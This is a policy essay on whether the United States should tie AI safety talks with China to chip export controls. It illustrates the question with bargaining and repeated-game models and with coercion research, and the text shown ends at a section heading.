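# Tying AI safety talks to export controls, and what arms control history shows about linkage

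## What linkage is and why it matters for AI safety talks

In diplomacy, issue linkage means making agreement or conduct on one issue depend on another. A government may offer trade in return for arms cuts, or refuse to discuss one dispute until the other side concedes in another. Linkage now matters between the United States and China because Washington restricts China's access to the advanced chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on, yet asks Beijing to cooperate on AI's dangers.

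AI talks and chip controls both advanced in the autumn of 2026. In September President Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), and the White House expected it to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called such practices "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to understandings between the two sides (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote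 access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).

The Commerce Department's stated reason for the rule had nothing to do with the dialogue, and neither Chinese ministry mentioned the dialogue in its protest. But at a first round of AI talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese negotiators had treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to chip export controls, according to four participants cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two issues can therefore become tied even if no one in Washington decides to tie them. It is unclear whether tying them on purpose would lead to more cooperation on AI safety or less.

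### AI chips and the controls on them

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, at the same time. Developers need thousands of them, wired together in data centres, to train a large model (the stage at which it acquires its abilities from data) and more to run it for users. Governments can monitor and restrict AI development much more easily through chips than through data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs draw so much power that outsiders can detect them, governments can withhold the chips, and the number of calculations is a measurable proxy for what a model can do.

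An export control is a rule that forbids selling a good or technology abroad or requires a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of such rules, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and issued further restrictions a year later. Ansari explains that the controls cover both chips above certain performance thresholds and the machines that make chips. They were meant to restrict China's access to processors that could support advanced AI development and military applications, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). This aim of denial does not depend on anything Beijing might concede in a negotiation.

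The controls have since moved in both directions. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications to sell China the H200, an older chip from the American designer Nvidia, case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Financial Express, sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and a 25% tariff applies. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. In November Nvidia stopped shipping even the licensed chips, without giving a reason. Beijing also restricts H200 imports because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. It is therefore unclear how much China would value access to chips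 as a concession.

The rule of November 2026 deals with remote access, the renting of computing power on chips in another country. A Chinese developer that could not buy a Blackwell chip could rent one in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide roughly a fifth of China's AI computing power, compared with an estimate of more than a third in April. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has suggested that the share could reach a quarter by the end of 2026.

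Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with headquarters in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives this threshold, which ChinaTalk converts into about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small cluster. Most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also require a licence. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and that BIS will judge their requests one at a time. Case-by-case licensing matters to negotiators because Washington can loosen or tighten it by degrees, which it cannot do with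 a flat ban.

### What AI safety talks can cover

"AI safety talks" can cover many subjects, some of which would require each side to give up much more than others. The most modest is a channel for incident alerts, which the two governments have agreed to set up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that pursues a task on its own over many steps) breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said that even for this channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

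Talks can also cover testing. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries had already agreed on a related matter, human control of weapons, when they committed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

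Limits on development would go much further. A treaty might cap the computing power used to train a model, and some of the proposals that Ansari reviews would enforce the cap inside the chips. Ansari also finds that the techniques most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. Bessent's agenda contained no limits of this kind. An alert channel requires a government to accept some embarrassment and give up a little secrecy, whereas a cap would restrict the AI development over which the two countries are competing. How much access to chips "AI safety cooperation" is worth therefore depends on the kind of cooperation.

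### Four ways of tying chips to the talks

*The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) defines linkage as a state making its course of action on one issue depend on another state's behaviour in a different issue area. This definition covers several practices that work quite differently. The chip examples that follow are invented.

In a package deal, each side gives ground on one issue to gain on another. Suppose Washington agrees to license 200,000 older chips a year, and Beijing agrees to make its AI companies report dangerous incidents through the shared channel. Neither would agree to its half without getting something in return. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, use the word "tie-in" for a requirement that agreements span several issues. A package is meant to enlarge the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to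 no deal. Whether it does depends on how much each side values each issue, which the next section makes precise using bargaining models.

A precondition is a demand that the other side must meet before talks on another issue start or continue. For example, Beijing might refuse to discuss model testing until Washington drops the licence requirement for Malaysia. In return, Beijing would offer only to attend the talks, and it could leave them the following week.

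Linked enforcement means punishing a breach of an existing agreement by withdrawing cooperation on another issue. Suppose Washington and Beijing have signed an accord on incident alerts, a Chinese laboratory loses control of an AI agent, Beijing conceals this for a month, and Washington responds by suspending all chip licences for half a year. An alert accord has few penalties of its own. The injured side could stop sending alerts, but that would leave both sides worse informed, so a penalty from another issue is attractive.

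Linkage can also be unintended, when a measure that one government takes for other reasons affects the talks. For example, American investigators might discover a smuggling route through a Thai port, the Commerce Department might close it, and Beijing might then call off the next session on AI incidents. Stein's definition fits Beijing's step but not Washington's, because only Beijing connected the measure to the talks. The November 2026 rule is close to a real example. The Chinese commerce ministry complained that such practices departed from what the two leaders had agreed, but it did not specify its countermeasures, and the leaders met anyway.

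### Why governments link issues

In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas traced issue linkage to the way changes in knowledge and changes in governments' objectives affect each other. He classified links by the reason for making them, separating tactical linkage, which joins unrelated issues only for bargaining advantage, from substantive linkage, which joins issues because solving one depends on the other.

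The two are not always easy to tell apart. Haas thought that negotiators at the United Nations talks on the law of the sea had packaged their issues too early, since ocean resources were a mixed collection "united only by the fact that they are situated on or under the water". A 2011 blog post, *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea*, quotes the passage and calls it simply wrong.

Whether the link between chips and AI safety talks is tactical or substantive depends on the subject of the talks. An alert channel works equally well whether China owns one million advanced chips or ten million, so tying it to export licences is tactical. The link between chips and a cap on training is substantive, because no one can check the cap without some idea of who holds how many chips and what they do with them. Chips would come up in talks on a cap even if neither side were looking for leverage.

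Kenneth Oye's study of the world economy in the 1930s and 1980s, *Economic Discrimination and Political Exchange* (1992), distinguishes exchange from extortion by what a government would do if no bargain were possible. In an exchange, the government offers to give up something it would otherwise do in its own interest, and asks for compensation. In extortion, it threatens to do something it would otherwise have no reason to do, and asks for something in return for not doing it. If Washington sincerely believes that selling H200 chips to China harms American security, offering licences in return for safety commitments is an exchange, because Washington gives up a restriction it values. If Washington would have been content to sell the chips all along, and bans them only to win concessions for lifting the ban, that is extortion.

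The two look alike from Beijing because the ban and the demand are the same. They differ only in American preferences, which Chinese officials cannot observe and have reason to doubt. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American initiative involving limits on a capability as "a trap". Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, lend some general support to that suspicion. They observed that most of the highly publicised linkages then under discussion appeared to be attempts to extend a dominant position from one area into others, though they also explored how linkage could serve both sides. A government that relies on pressure therefore has to supply assurance, a credible promise that the pressure will stop if the target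 complies, because the target otherwise has little reason to do so.

Linkage only partly overlaps with sanctions. Governments can impose sanctions to punish a rival, weaken it or satisfy voters at home without seeking a bargain. A sanction becomes part of a linkage when its removal depends on the target's conduct on another issue. The export controls of October 2022 were not linkage, judging by their stated purpose, but they would become linkage if an official offered to relax them in return for something. Linkage can also work without sanctions, for example when a government offers a new benefit.

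Linkage also differs from a cash side payment. Washington could in principle pay Beijing a billion dollars to join an alert system. Money can be divided into any amount, and both sides can easily judge its value. Chips are worth different amounts to buyer and seller, which creates room for a trade, but they are also used to train models. Trading them for safety commitments provides the means to build more powerful systems, which may add to the danger that the talks are supposed to reduce.

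### Four positions

American policy could go in four directions, which a later section evaluates. The first is to trade chips for safety, relaxing some controls in return for commitments that Beijing would not otherwise make. The second is to tighten the controls until Beijing prefers cooperation to resistance. The third, delinking, is to separate the issues so that the two governments can settle questions of safety while the chip dispute continues. The fourth is to keep a lead so large that China gives up hope of catching up and has reason to listen.

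Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, has described the situation that this last position would change. In remarks reported by VOA, he said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Keeping a lead and pressing harder both call for strict controls today. The two aims conflict if Beijing agrees to cooperate, because pressure works as a bargain only if Washington is prepared to ease the controls, and the lead would not last if it did.

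## How joining two issues can make or break an agreement

Whether Washington could use access to chips to obtain or enforce safety commitments depends on how much each side values each issue. Economists and political scientists use models of exchange to study which deals two governments would sign, and models of repeated games to study which deals they would keep. The payoffs in the examples below are invented and measure whatever each government cares about.

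### Trading one issue for another

Suppose country A wants an AI safety measure, such as compulsory incident reports, from which A would gain 6 points and country B would lose 2. B wants A to ease its chip controls, from which B would gain 5 and A would lose 3. Each country would refuse the other's proposal on its own because it would lose from it. If they combine the two, A gains 6 − 3 = 3 and B gains 5 − 2 = 3, so both sign.

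Tollison and Willett took this logic from the economic theory of exchange. A could instead pay B 3 in cash to accept the safety measure, but governments rarely make such payments, as Conconi points out in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (2018), a survey of the economic theory.

The package can include only part of the easing that B wants. If A grants a share x of it, A gains 6 − 3x and B gains 5x − 2. B breaks even when x is 0.4, and A then gains 4.8. With full easing, each side gains 3. Both sides therefore gain from any share above 0.4, up to full easing, and case-by-case licensing would let Washington settle anywhere in that range.

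The package works because A cares more about safety than about chips, while B has the opposite priorities. If B came to value the chips at less than 2, even full easing would not make up for the cost of the safety measure. That could happen if Beijing's preference for domestic processors grew strong enough. As a rival, A might also see B's gain as a loss to itself. If A counted half of the 5 that B gains from easing as a further loss, easing would cost A 5.5 instead of 3, and A's net gain from the package would be only 0.5.

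### How a link can lose a deal that both sides want

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, examined what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. He found that adding an issue can create or enlarge the bargaining range, but it can also shrink or destroy that range, or let one side use its power for a one-sided gain.

Suppose the safety measure is worth 1 to B instead of −2. Both sides now gain from it, so it would pass alone, with 6 for A and 1 for B. But if B refuses to sign unless A also eases its chip controls, and easing them is worth −7 to A, the package leaves A with −1 and A walks away. A misses out on 6 and B on 1, although both favored the safety measure from the start. B might make this mistake if it underestimated how much A would lose by easing the controls, or if it had made the demand in public and could not back down.

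If A loses only 3 by easing the controls, B can gain by demanding it. A prefers the package, which gives it 3, to no deal. B gets 1 from the safety measure and 5 from the chips, or 6 instead of 1. But B succeeds only if A believes that B would otherwise reject the safety measure. If A knows that B gains from the measure, A can offer it alone and wait. B therefore has a reason to pretend not to care about safety. The pretence may also limit what B does outside the talks, because a government that claims not to worry about runaway AI would undermine that claim by announcing a large research programme on the subject or passing strict rules at home.

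A then has to guess whether B is bluffing. Suppose A can make one final offer, either the safety measure alone or the full package. A thinks that with probability p B is bluffing and would gain 1 from the safety measure. Otherwise B is sincere and would lose 2 from it. The full package brings A 3 in either case. The safety measure alone brings A 6 if B is bluffing and nothing if B is sincere, because a sincere B would refuse it, so it brings A 6p on average. A therefore offers the safety measure alone if p is above one half, and the talks then fail if B is sincere. A has less reason to gamble if it can ease its export controls partially. Offering the safety measure with just over 40% of the easing brings A almost 4.8 whether or not B is bluffing, so A offers the safety measure alone only if p is above about 0.8.

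At the 2024 talks in Switzerland, Chinese negotiators turned the discussion to chips. They may have done so because Beijing cared little about runaway AI, or because it did care but wanted more in return for its cooperation.

### Punishing a breach on one issue through another

The exchange model assumes that both sides deliver what they promise. But if A eased its controls in January, B would already have its gain of 5 by June and would still lose 2 by starting to report incidents. No court could force B to report them. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each side keeps it because breaking it would lose them more later than they would gain now.

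The usual model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The two governments play it repeatedly, with no known end. In each round, a government receives R if both cooperate, or T if it cheats while the other cooperates. After a breach, cooperation never returns and each side receives P in every later round. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.5, a government values a gain in the next round half as much as the same gain now.

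Cooperating for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore holds if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The more a government gains by cheating, and the less it loses when cooperation breaks down, the more patient it has to be for cooperation to last. At a discount factor of 0.5, all future rounds together count as much as the present one. Cooperation then holds if the one-time gain from cheating, T − R, is no larger than the loss in each later round, R − P.

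Suppose both governments have a discount factor of 0.5 and an AI safety accord has T = 5, R = 3 and P = 2. A government that cheats gains 2 now but loses only 1 later, so the accord fails. It would need a discount factor of at least 0.67. A trade agreement between the same governments has T = 5, R = 4 and P = 0. A government that cheats on trade gains 1 now but loses 4 later. The trade agreement needs a discount factor of only 0.2, well below 0.5, so it holds.

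Suppose the governments now agree that a breach of either agreement ends both. A government that means to cheat will cheat on both at once, since it will lose both anyway. It gains 2 + 1 = 3 and loses 1 + 4 = 5. The joined agreements need a discount factor of at least 3/8, or 0.375, and both hold. The threat of losing the trade agreement is more than enough to prevent cheating on trade, so it can also help prevent cheating on the safety accord.

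The result changes if trade cooperation is weaker. With T = 5, R = 3.2 and P = 1, the trade agreement needs a discount factor of 0.45 and barely holds alone. When it is joined to the safety accord, the combined gain from cheating is 3.8 and the combined loss is 3.2. The pair needs a discount factor of about 0.54, so both agreements fail, including the trade agreement that worked alone.

| | T | R | P | Gain from cheating | Loss in each later round | Discount factor needed | Holds at 0.5? |
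|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | No |
| Strong trade alone | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Safety and strong trade joined | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.375 | Yes |
| Weak trade alone | 5 | 3.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Safety and weak trade joined | 10 | 6.2 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.54 | No |

McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, proved that players of several repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas can cooperate in games where cooperation would be irrational if each game stood alone. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, analysed the same effect among firms that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high. Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, describes it as surplus credibility in one relationship spilling over to another that has too little. These results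 concern what rational players could do. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, observed that direct and systematic evidence of what governments actually do had been lacking.

A surplus is essential. Bernheim and Whinston also showed, as Conconi explains, that joining issues doesn't help if the players and the issues are alike and the payoffs on one issue don't depend on the other. Cheating on two copies of the safety accord would bring a gain of 4 for a loss of 2, so the pair would still need a discount factor of 0.67.

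### Optional and rigid links

The weak trade agreement fell only because the link was rigid, so the two governments could not keep one agreement when the other failed. If they had been free to choose, they could have left the issues separate and kept trade. Having the option of joint punishments doesn't stop them from sustaining anything they could sustain with separate ones. For this reason, *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão 2002) reports that firms in Bernheim and Whinston's model can always achieve at least as much collusion by pooling their markets as by keeping them apart.

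The guarantee holds only if each side can see what the other does and they choose jointly to link the issues. If B alone insists on getting chips in exchange for a safety measure, only B has a choice about the link, and the deal can still fail.

Even a link that both governments choose may strengthen one agreement by weakening the other. Limão modelled two countries that set import tariffs and taxes on pollution. If the governments value the two policies independently and one agreement is easier to enforce than the other, joint punishment leads to higher pollution taxes but also higher tariffs, or to lower tariffs but also lower pollution taxes. The strong trade agreement in the table avoided this because it had more enforcement power than it needed. Had the governments already used that surplus to cut tariffs further, they would have had to weaken the trade agreement to support the safety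 agreement.

Linking two issues strengthens both agreements only if the issues interact in the right way. In Limão's model, they do when a government would gain less by cheating on both than the sum of what it would gain by cheating on each alone. He finds that this requires pollution that crosses borders, governments that care a good deal about it, and weak lobbies in the industries that compete with imports. Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, likewise finds that linkage adds enforcement power when the issues are substitutes, meaning that a government that succeeds on one has less need to succeed on the other. Losing both at once then hurts more than the two separate losses combined. The effect is reversed when the issues are complements, and Spagnolo suggests that governments may then do better to hand them to separate national agencies.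 Limão calls his favourable case "strategic complements", but his term describes how the policies affect each other, whereas Spagnolo's terms describe how the benefits combine.

By this test, a chip agreement and a training cap may be a bad pair. A country that broke both could use the extra chips for secret training, so it would gain more than it would from the two breaches separately. In the joined example with strong trade, cheating gained a country 3 and lost it 5. If breaking both agreements gained it 6 instead, neither would hold. This problem is smaller for an alert channel, because hiding an accident does not make a country's chips more useful.

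With more than two countries, a rigid link affects who joins an agreement. Conconi and Perroni model three identical countries that trade with each other and share polluted air. Each country can sign agreements on trade, pollution or both, with one partner or two. The model assumes that countries keep whatever agreements they sign, so a country can escape its share of the burden only by staying out. Conconi and Perroni then impose a tie-in, which forbids agreements on a single issue, and check whether all three countries still want to cooperate on both issues.

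In one example where trade matters a great deal, full cooperation gives each of three countries a payoff of 0.722. If the trade and pollution agreements are separate, one country could stay in the trade agreement but leave the other two to cut pollution. It would still enjoy the cleaner air, and its payoff would rise to 0.742 while the others' fell to 0.697 each. The other two would tolerate this because any retaliation would leave them worse off. If the agreements are linked, a country that leaves the pollution agreement must also leave the trade agreement. Its payoff would then fall to 0.642, so it stays in both.

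In another example trade matters little, and the tie-in has the opposite effect. Full cooperation gives each country a payoff of 0.907. A country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923 if the other two keep cutting pollution, because it loses little trade and still benefits from the cleaner air. Without the tie-in, the other two would respond by ending their pollution cuts and keeping only their trade agreement. That would raise their own payoffs slightly, from 0.866 to 0.868, and leave the deserter with 0.859, so no country would desert. The tie-in rules out an agreement on trade alone, so the other two could end their pollution cuts only by giving up trade as well, which would lower their payoffs to 0.863. They therefore keep both agreements, and a country does better by deserting.

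Conconi and Perroni also ran the model for 190 combinations of two parameters, one for the importance of trade and one for how the damage from pollution grows. The tie-in made a difference in 37% of them. In nine out of ten of those cases, it held together an agreement that would otherwise have failed, and in the rest it broke one that would otherwise have held. Because the parameter values were assumed, these shares don't measure how often tie-ins help in practice. They also depend on how the countries divide their gains. Under another standard rule, called Nash bargaining, the tie-in made no difference in either of the two examples above. Conconi and Perroni conclude that tie-ins can help only with environmental problems that are small compared with the stakes in trade, and are more likely to hinder agreement on something as large as climate change.

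This free riding would matter mainly if an agreement needed countries besides the United States and China, such as a training cap that a third country with large data centres could refuse to join. If that country depended on American chips, the threat of losing access to them would put heavy pressure on it. If it did not, an all-or-nothing rule could make it harder for Washington and Beijing to respond to a refusal.

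Governments might not choose a rigid link even where it would help. In *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori model countries that vote on the link before talks begin, and the link requires a unanimous vote. They point out that a link may bring more countries into an environmental agreement but drive some out of the agreement tied to it, such as one on joint research. In their model, a country votes for the link only if its worst result with the link is better than its best result without it. This rule is very cautious, but a government that values an existing agreement might well reason similarly.

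### Vetoes at home

Most of these models treat each government as a single actor with one set of preferences. In a real government, each added issue brings in people with power over it who may have had no interest in the original one. Suppose a committee of A's legislature can block any easing of chip controls, and counts easing them as a loss of 7 where the president counts it as a loss of 3. The committee has no objection to incident reports alone, which are worth 6. It rejects the package, which it values at 6 − 7 = −1, so the president's addition of chips to win over B has given opponents at home a veto.

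Limão points out that if joint punishment strengthens environmental cooperation but weakens trade cooperation, a country may gain overall while some groups within it lose, and those groups can vote the arrangement down. But adding issues can also bring in supporters. A chip company that would never lobby for incident reports might lobby hard for a package that reopened the Chinese market.

Promises at home and abroad can support each other, just as two international agreements can. In Lohmann's model, a domestic breach can cause international cooperation to break down, and vice versa. A president who had tied a promise to Congress to a deal with Beijing would lose both by breaking either, so Congress and Beijing would each have more reason to trust the president. But a quarrel in Washington could then end cooperation with China. Lohmann also identifies conditions in which governments are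 better off keeping domestic and international issues separate.

Even without vetoes, a larger agenda takes longer to negotiate. Sebenius warned of unintended complexity and unforeseen links between issues. Conconi cites bargaining costs as one reason governments link issues less often than the simple theory of exchange suggests.

### When a breach is hard to see

The enforcement examples above also make the stronger assumption that each side can see whether the other has kept its word. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, examines two firms that have agreed to keep their prices high but cannot see what the other charges. When a firm's sales collapse, it cannot tell whether the cause is weak demand or a secret price cut by its rival. To deter secret cuts, the firms have to start a price war after bad sales even if nobody has cheated.

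Suppose the firms meet in two markets, and in each there is a one-in-four chance that demand fails. If they treat the markets separately, the chance that cooperation breaks down in both is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and the chance that it breaks down in only one is 6/16. If a bad result in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance of losing both rises to 1/16 + 6/16 = 7/16. The chance that cooperation survives in both is 9/16 either way.

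Linking two agreements exposes each to false alarms in the other, and even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose a safety accord and a trade agreement each have an independent 5% chance every year of ending because of a false alarm. On its own, the trade agreement has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If the two are linked so that a false alarm in either ends both, the chance drops to about 36%. False alarms are a serious possibility with AI incidents. If an AI agent running on Chinese servers broke into an American hospital's network, officials in Washington might have to decide how to respond before they knew whether a criminal, a careless laboratory or the Chinese state was responsible.

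Thomas considers these punishments too simple and looks for better ones. The firms can respond more mildly to a bad signal in one market and more harshly to bad signals in both. Linkage then helps in some cases. If the firms can cooperate in one market but demand in the other is too unreliable for cooperation, joining the two can raise profits in the first. A firm that considers cheating there faces a high chance that the other market will also do badly, which would trigger the harsher punishment.

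The same scheme fails if both markets are too predictable. A firm can then cheat in one, rely on the other to look normal, and blame bad luck for its rival's poor sales. It can also fail when one market is fully transparent and the other is not. Firms impose the harsh punishment only when both markets look bad, and a transparent market never looks bad unless someone cheats there, so the threat does not deter a firm from cheating only in the other.

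Thomas studied firms that set prices, and governments can investigate in ways his firms cannot. But chips and AI safety differ in visibility in much the same way. Licensed chip sales leave customs records, while a laboratory might conceal an accident for months. If Washington could not tell a concealed accident from no accident, the spare enforcement power of a chip agreement might do little to make Beijing report an accident, even where joining the agreements should work in theory.

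## Why pressure can harden a rival, and what statistical tests and experiments show

Pressure often makes a target more resistant, although in the simplest bargaining models it can only help the side that applies it. In those models, if Washington makes refusal more painful, Beijing becomes readier to agree. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro report in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that Robert Art and Patrick Cronin examined 15 prominent American attempts at coercion and found no complete successes and more failures than qualified successes. At least four mechanisms can make a target harden, and a government that wants to avoid them has to address each differently.

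### Fear of further demands

A government may refuse a small concession because it expects a larger demand to follow. In the earlier example, country B gained 5 from full easing of chip controls and lost 2 by reporting AI incidents, for a net gain of 3. Suppose B now thinks that if it agrees to report incidents, there is an even chance that A will then demand inspections of B's data centres, and that B would lose another 8 by giving way. The expected loss of 4 is larger than the gain of 3, so B refuses to report incidents as well.

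In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argues that governments that expect to clash again worry about how a concession today would affect the next clash. Conceding might give the other side a material advantage or make the government that conceded look like an easy target. Allies worry less about both. The paradox is that governments are most willing to sanction their adversaries, who concede least, and are reluctant to sanction their allies, who would concede more.

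Todd Sechser's statistical work on military threats also suggests that targets resist because they fear further demands. Cebul and colleagues report that he found targets resist more often when the challenger is nearby, has attacked them before or can project power over long distances, all of which make further demands more likely. His data could not show directly that this fear caused the refusals.

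Cebul and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that the fear is stronger when possible future demands resemble the present one. Giving way then reveals more about how the target will respond next time. AI safety demands resemble one another, since a government that receives an incident report may well ask to see the laboratory where the incident happened. Beijing might therefore find a modest reporting duty harder to accept than an equally burdensome but unrelated concession, such as buying more American soybeans.

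### Doubt that the pressure will stop

Pressure can also fail if the target does not believe it will be safe after complying. Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step gives that person a choice only if he believes he will be safe when he stops. In 2002 and 2003 the Bush administration would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up banned weapons, and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this undercut its threats. Muammar Gaddafi obtained such an assurance before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, but the United States intervened militarily against him in 2011, which gave later targets a reason to doubt American assurances.

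Reid Pauly's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) calls the underlying difficulty the assurance dilemma and studies it in the Iranian nuclear talks. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book on coercion, Pauly explains that when a government makes its threats more credible and more severe, it weakens its promise to stop.

The chip example shows how this can happen. If B thinks A will ease its controls with probability q after B complies, B expects to gain 5q − 2, so it complies only if q is at least 0.4. Suppose B puts q at 0.5 and is ready to comply. A then tightens the controls, so that lifting them would be worth 8 to B instead of 5. But B concludes from the new rules, and the speeches that go with them, that A wants to hold it back whatever B does, and it lowers its estimate of q to 0.2. B now expects 8 × 0.2 − 2 = −0.4, so it refuses, although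 it would have complied before A tightened the controls.

Cebul and colleagues argue that power has the same double effect. A stronger state can carry out its threats more easily, but it can also make further demands later. They think this helps explain why the United States, with its unmatched military, so often fails at coercion. They also mention Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's rival explanation, that American threats require so little sacrifice to carry out that other states learn little from them about American resolve.

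They tested their theory with a survey experiment, which compares the answers of randomly chosen groups given different versions of a story. In March 2018, a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu Islands, and threatened unspecified "active measures" if Washington refused. The versions differed in whether China or the United States was militarily superior in the region, and in whether China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide another island chain with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

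Respondents who read that China had kept its word trusted its assurances more, by about 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Their view of its threats did not change. They were also about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Chinese military superiority lowered trust in China's assurances by about 0.18 points but raised belief in its threats by about 0.40.

Respondents were therefore less willing to resist a stronger China, which is evidence against the claim that pressure always hardens its target. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent saw about an even chance that China would carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat much more convincing. If a target already expects the threat to be carried out, more power might add little to the threat and still weaken the assurance. Beijing hardly needs convincing that Washington will restrict chips, because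 Washington has done so since 2022. A record of easing controls when China met the agreed terms would probably help a bargain more than another restriction would. That record is hard to build with controls that Washington imposed to deny China the technology, because American officials could keep them for that reason even after Beijing complied.

### Anger and status

Pressure can also harden a target by making it angry or making retreat look humiliating. The target may then resist even if it believes that giving in would end the pressure and bring no further demands. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) calls an increase in the target's resolve "provocation" and explains it by reputation, which is useful in later disputes, and by honour, which people defend for its own sake.

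History alone can't easily establish that provocation exists. American support for war with Japan jumped after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, but Americans also learned something about Japan's ambitions from the attack. Dafoe and colleagues therefore designed a survey experiment to separate the effect of suffering harm from the effect of learning about the enemy. In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about a dispute with China over American military access to the East China Sea, in one of five versions assigned with equal probability.

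One group of respondents read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane and killed the pilot, while another read about no incident. Among those who read about the shootdown, 64% were willing to use force to back American claims, compared with 40% of the other group. They were also more willing to run at least a low risk of war (58% versus 42%) and to accept some American military deaths (38% versus 27%). These effects were six to ten times as large as the effect of telling respondents that the United States was militarily superior in the region.

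The shooting might still have changed people's beliefs about China's intentions. Two further groups therefore read that a Chinese plane had made several dangerous passes close to an American one. In one version the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. Chinese behaviour was the same in both versions, and both groups held similar views of China's intentions and military strength. Even so, 58% supported force after the collision, compared with 46% after the near miss. Willingness to bear economic costs rose from 58% to 66%. Tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war also rose, but those increases could have been due to chance.

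The last group read that an American pilot had died when his plane crashed in a storm on a routine patrol. His death had no measurable effect on resolve, so a wish to give a death some purpose does not by itself explain the reaction to the collision. People who read about the shooting or the collision cared more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot.

These numbers don't apply to chip controls, because chip controls kill no one. Dafoe and colleagues conclude from their review of history that an act provokes more if it looks aggressive, disrespectful, public or intentional, and especially if someone dies. Demands can provoke without physical harm. In the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, French agents asked American diplomats for a bribe, and the American public responded with fury and support for a stronger military. An export ban is public and intentional, and an official who announces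 that its purpose is to keep China behind adds an insult to the material loss. Washington could reduce this risk by making its demands in private, as governments often do.

### Investment in substitutes

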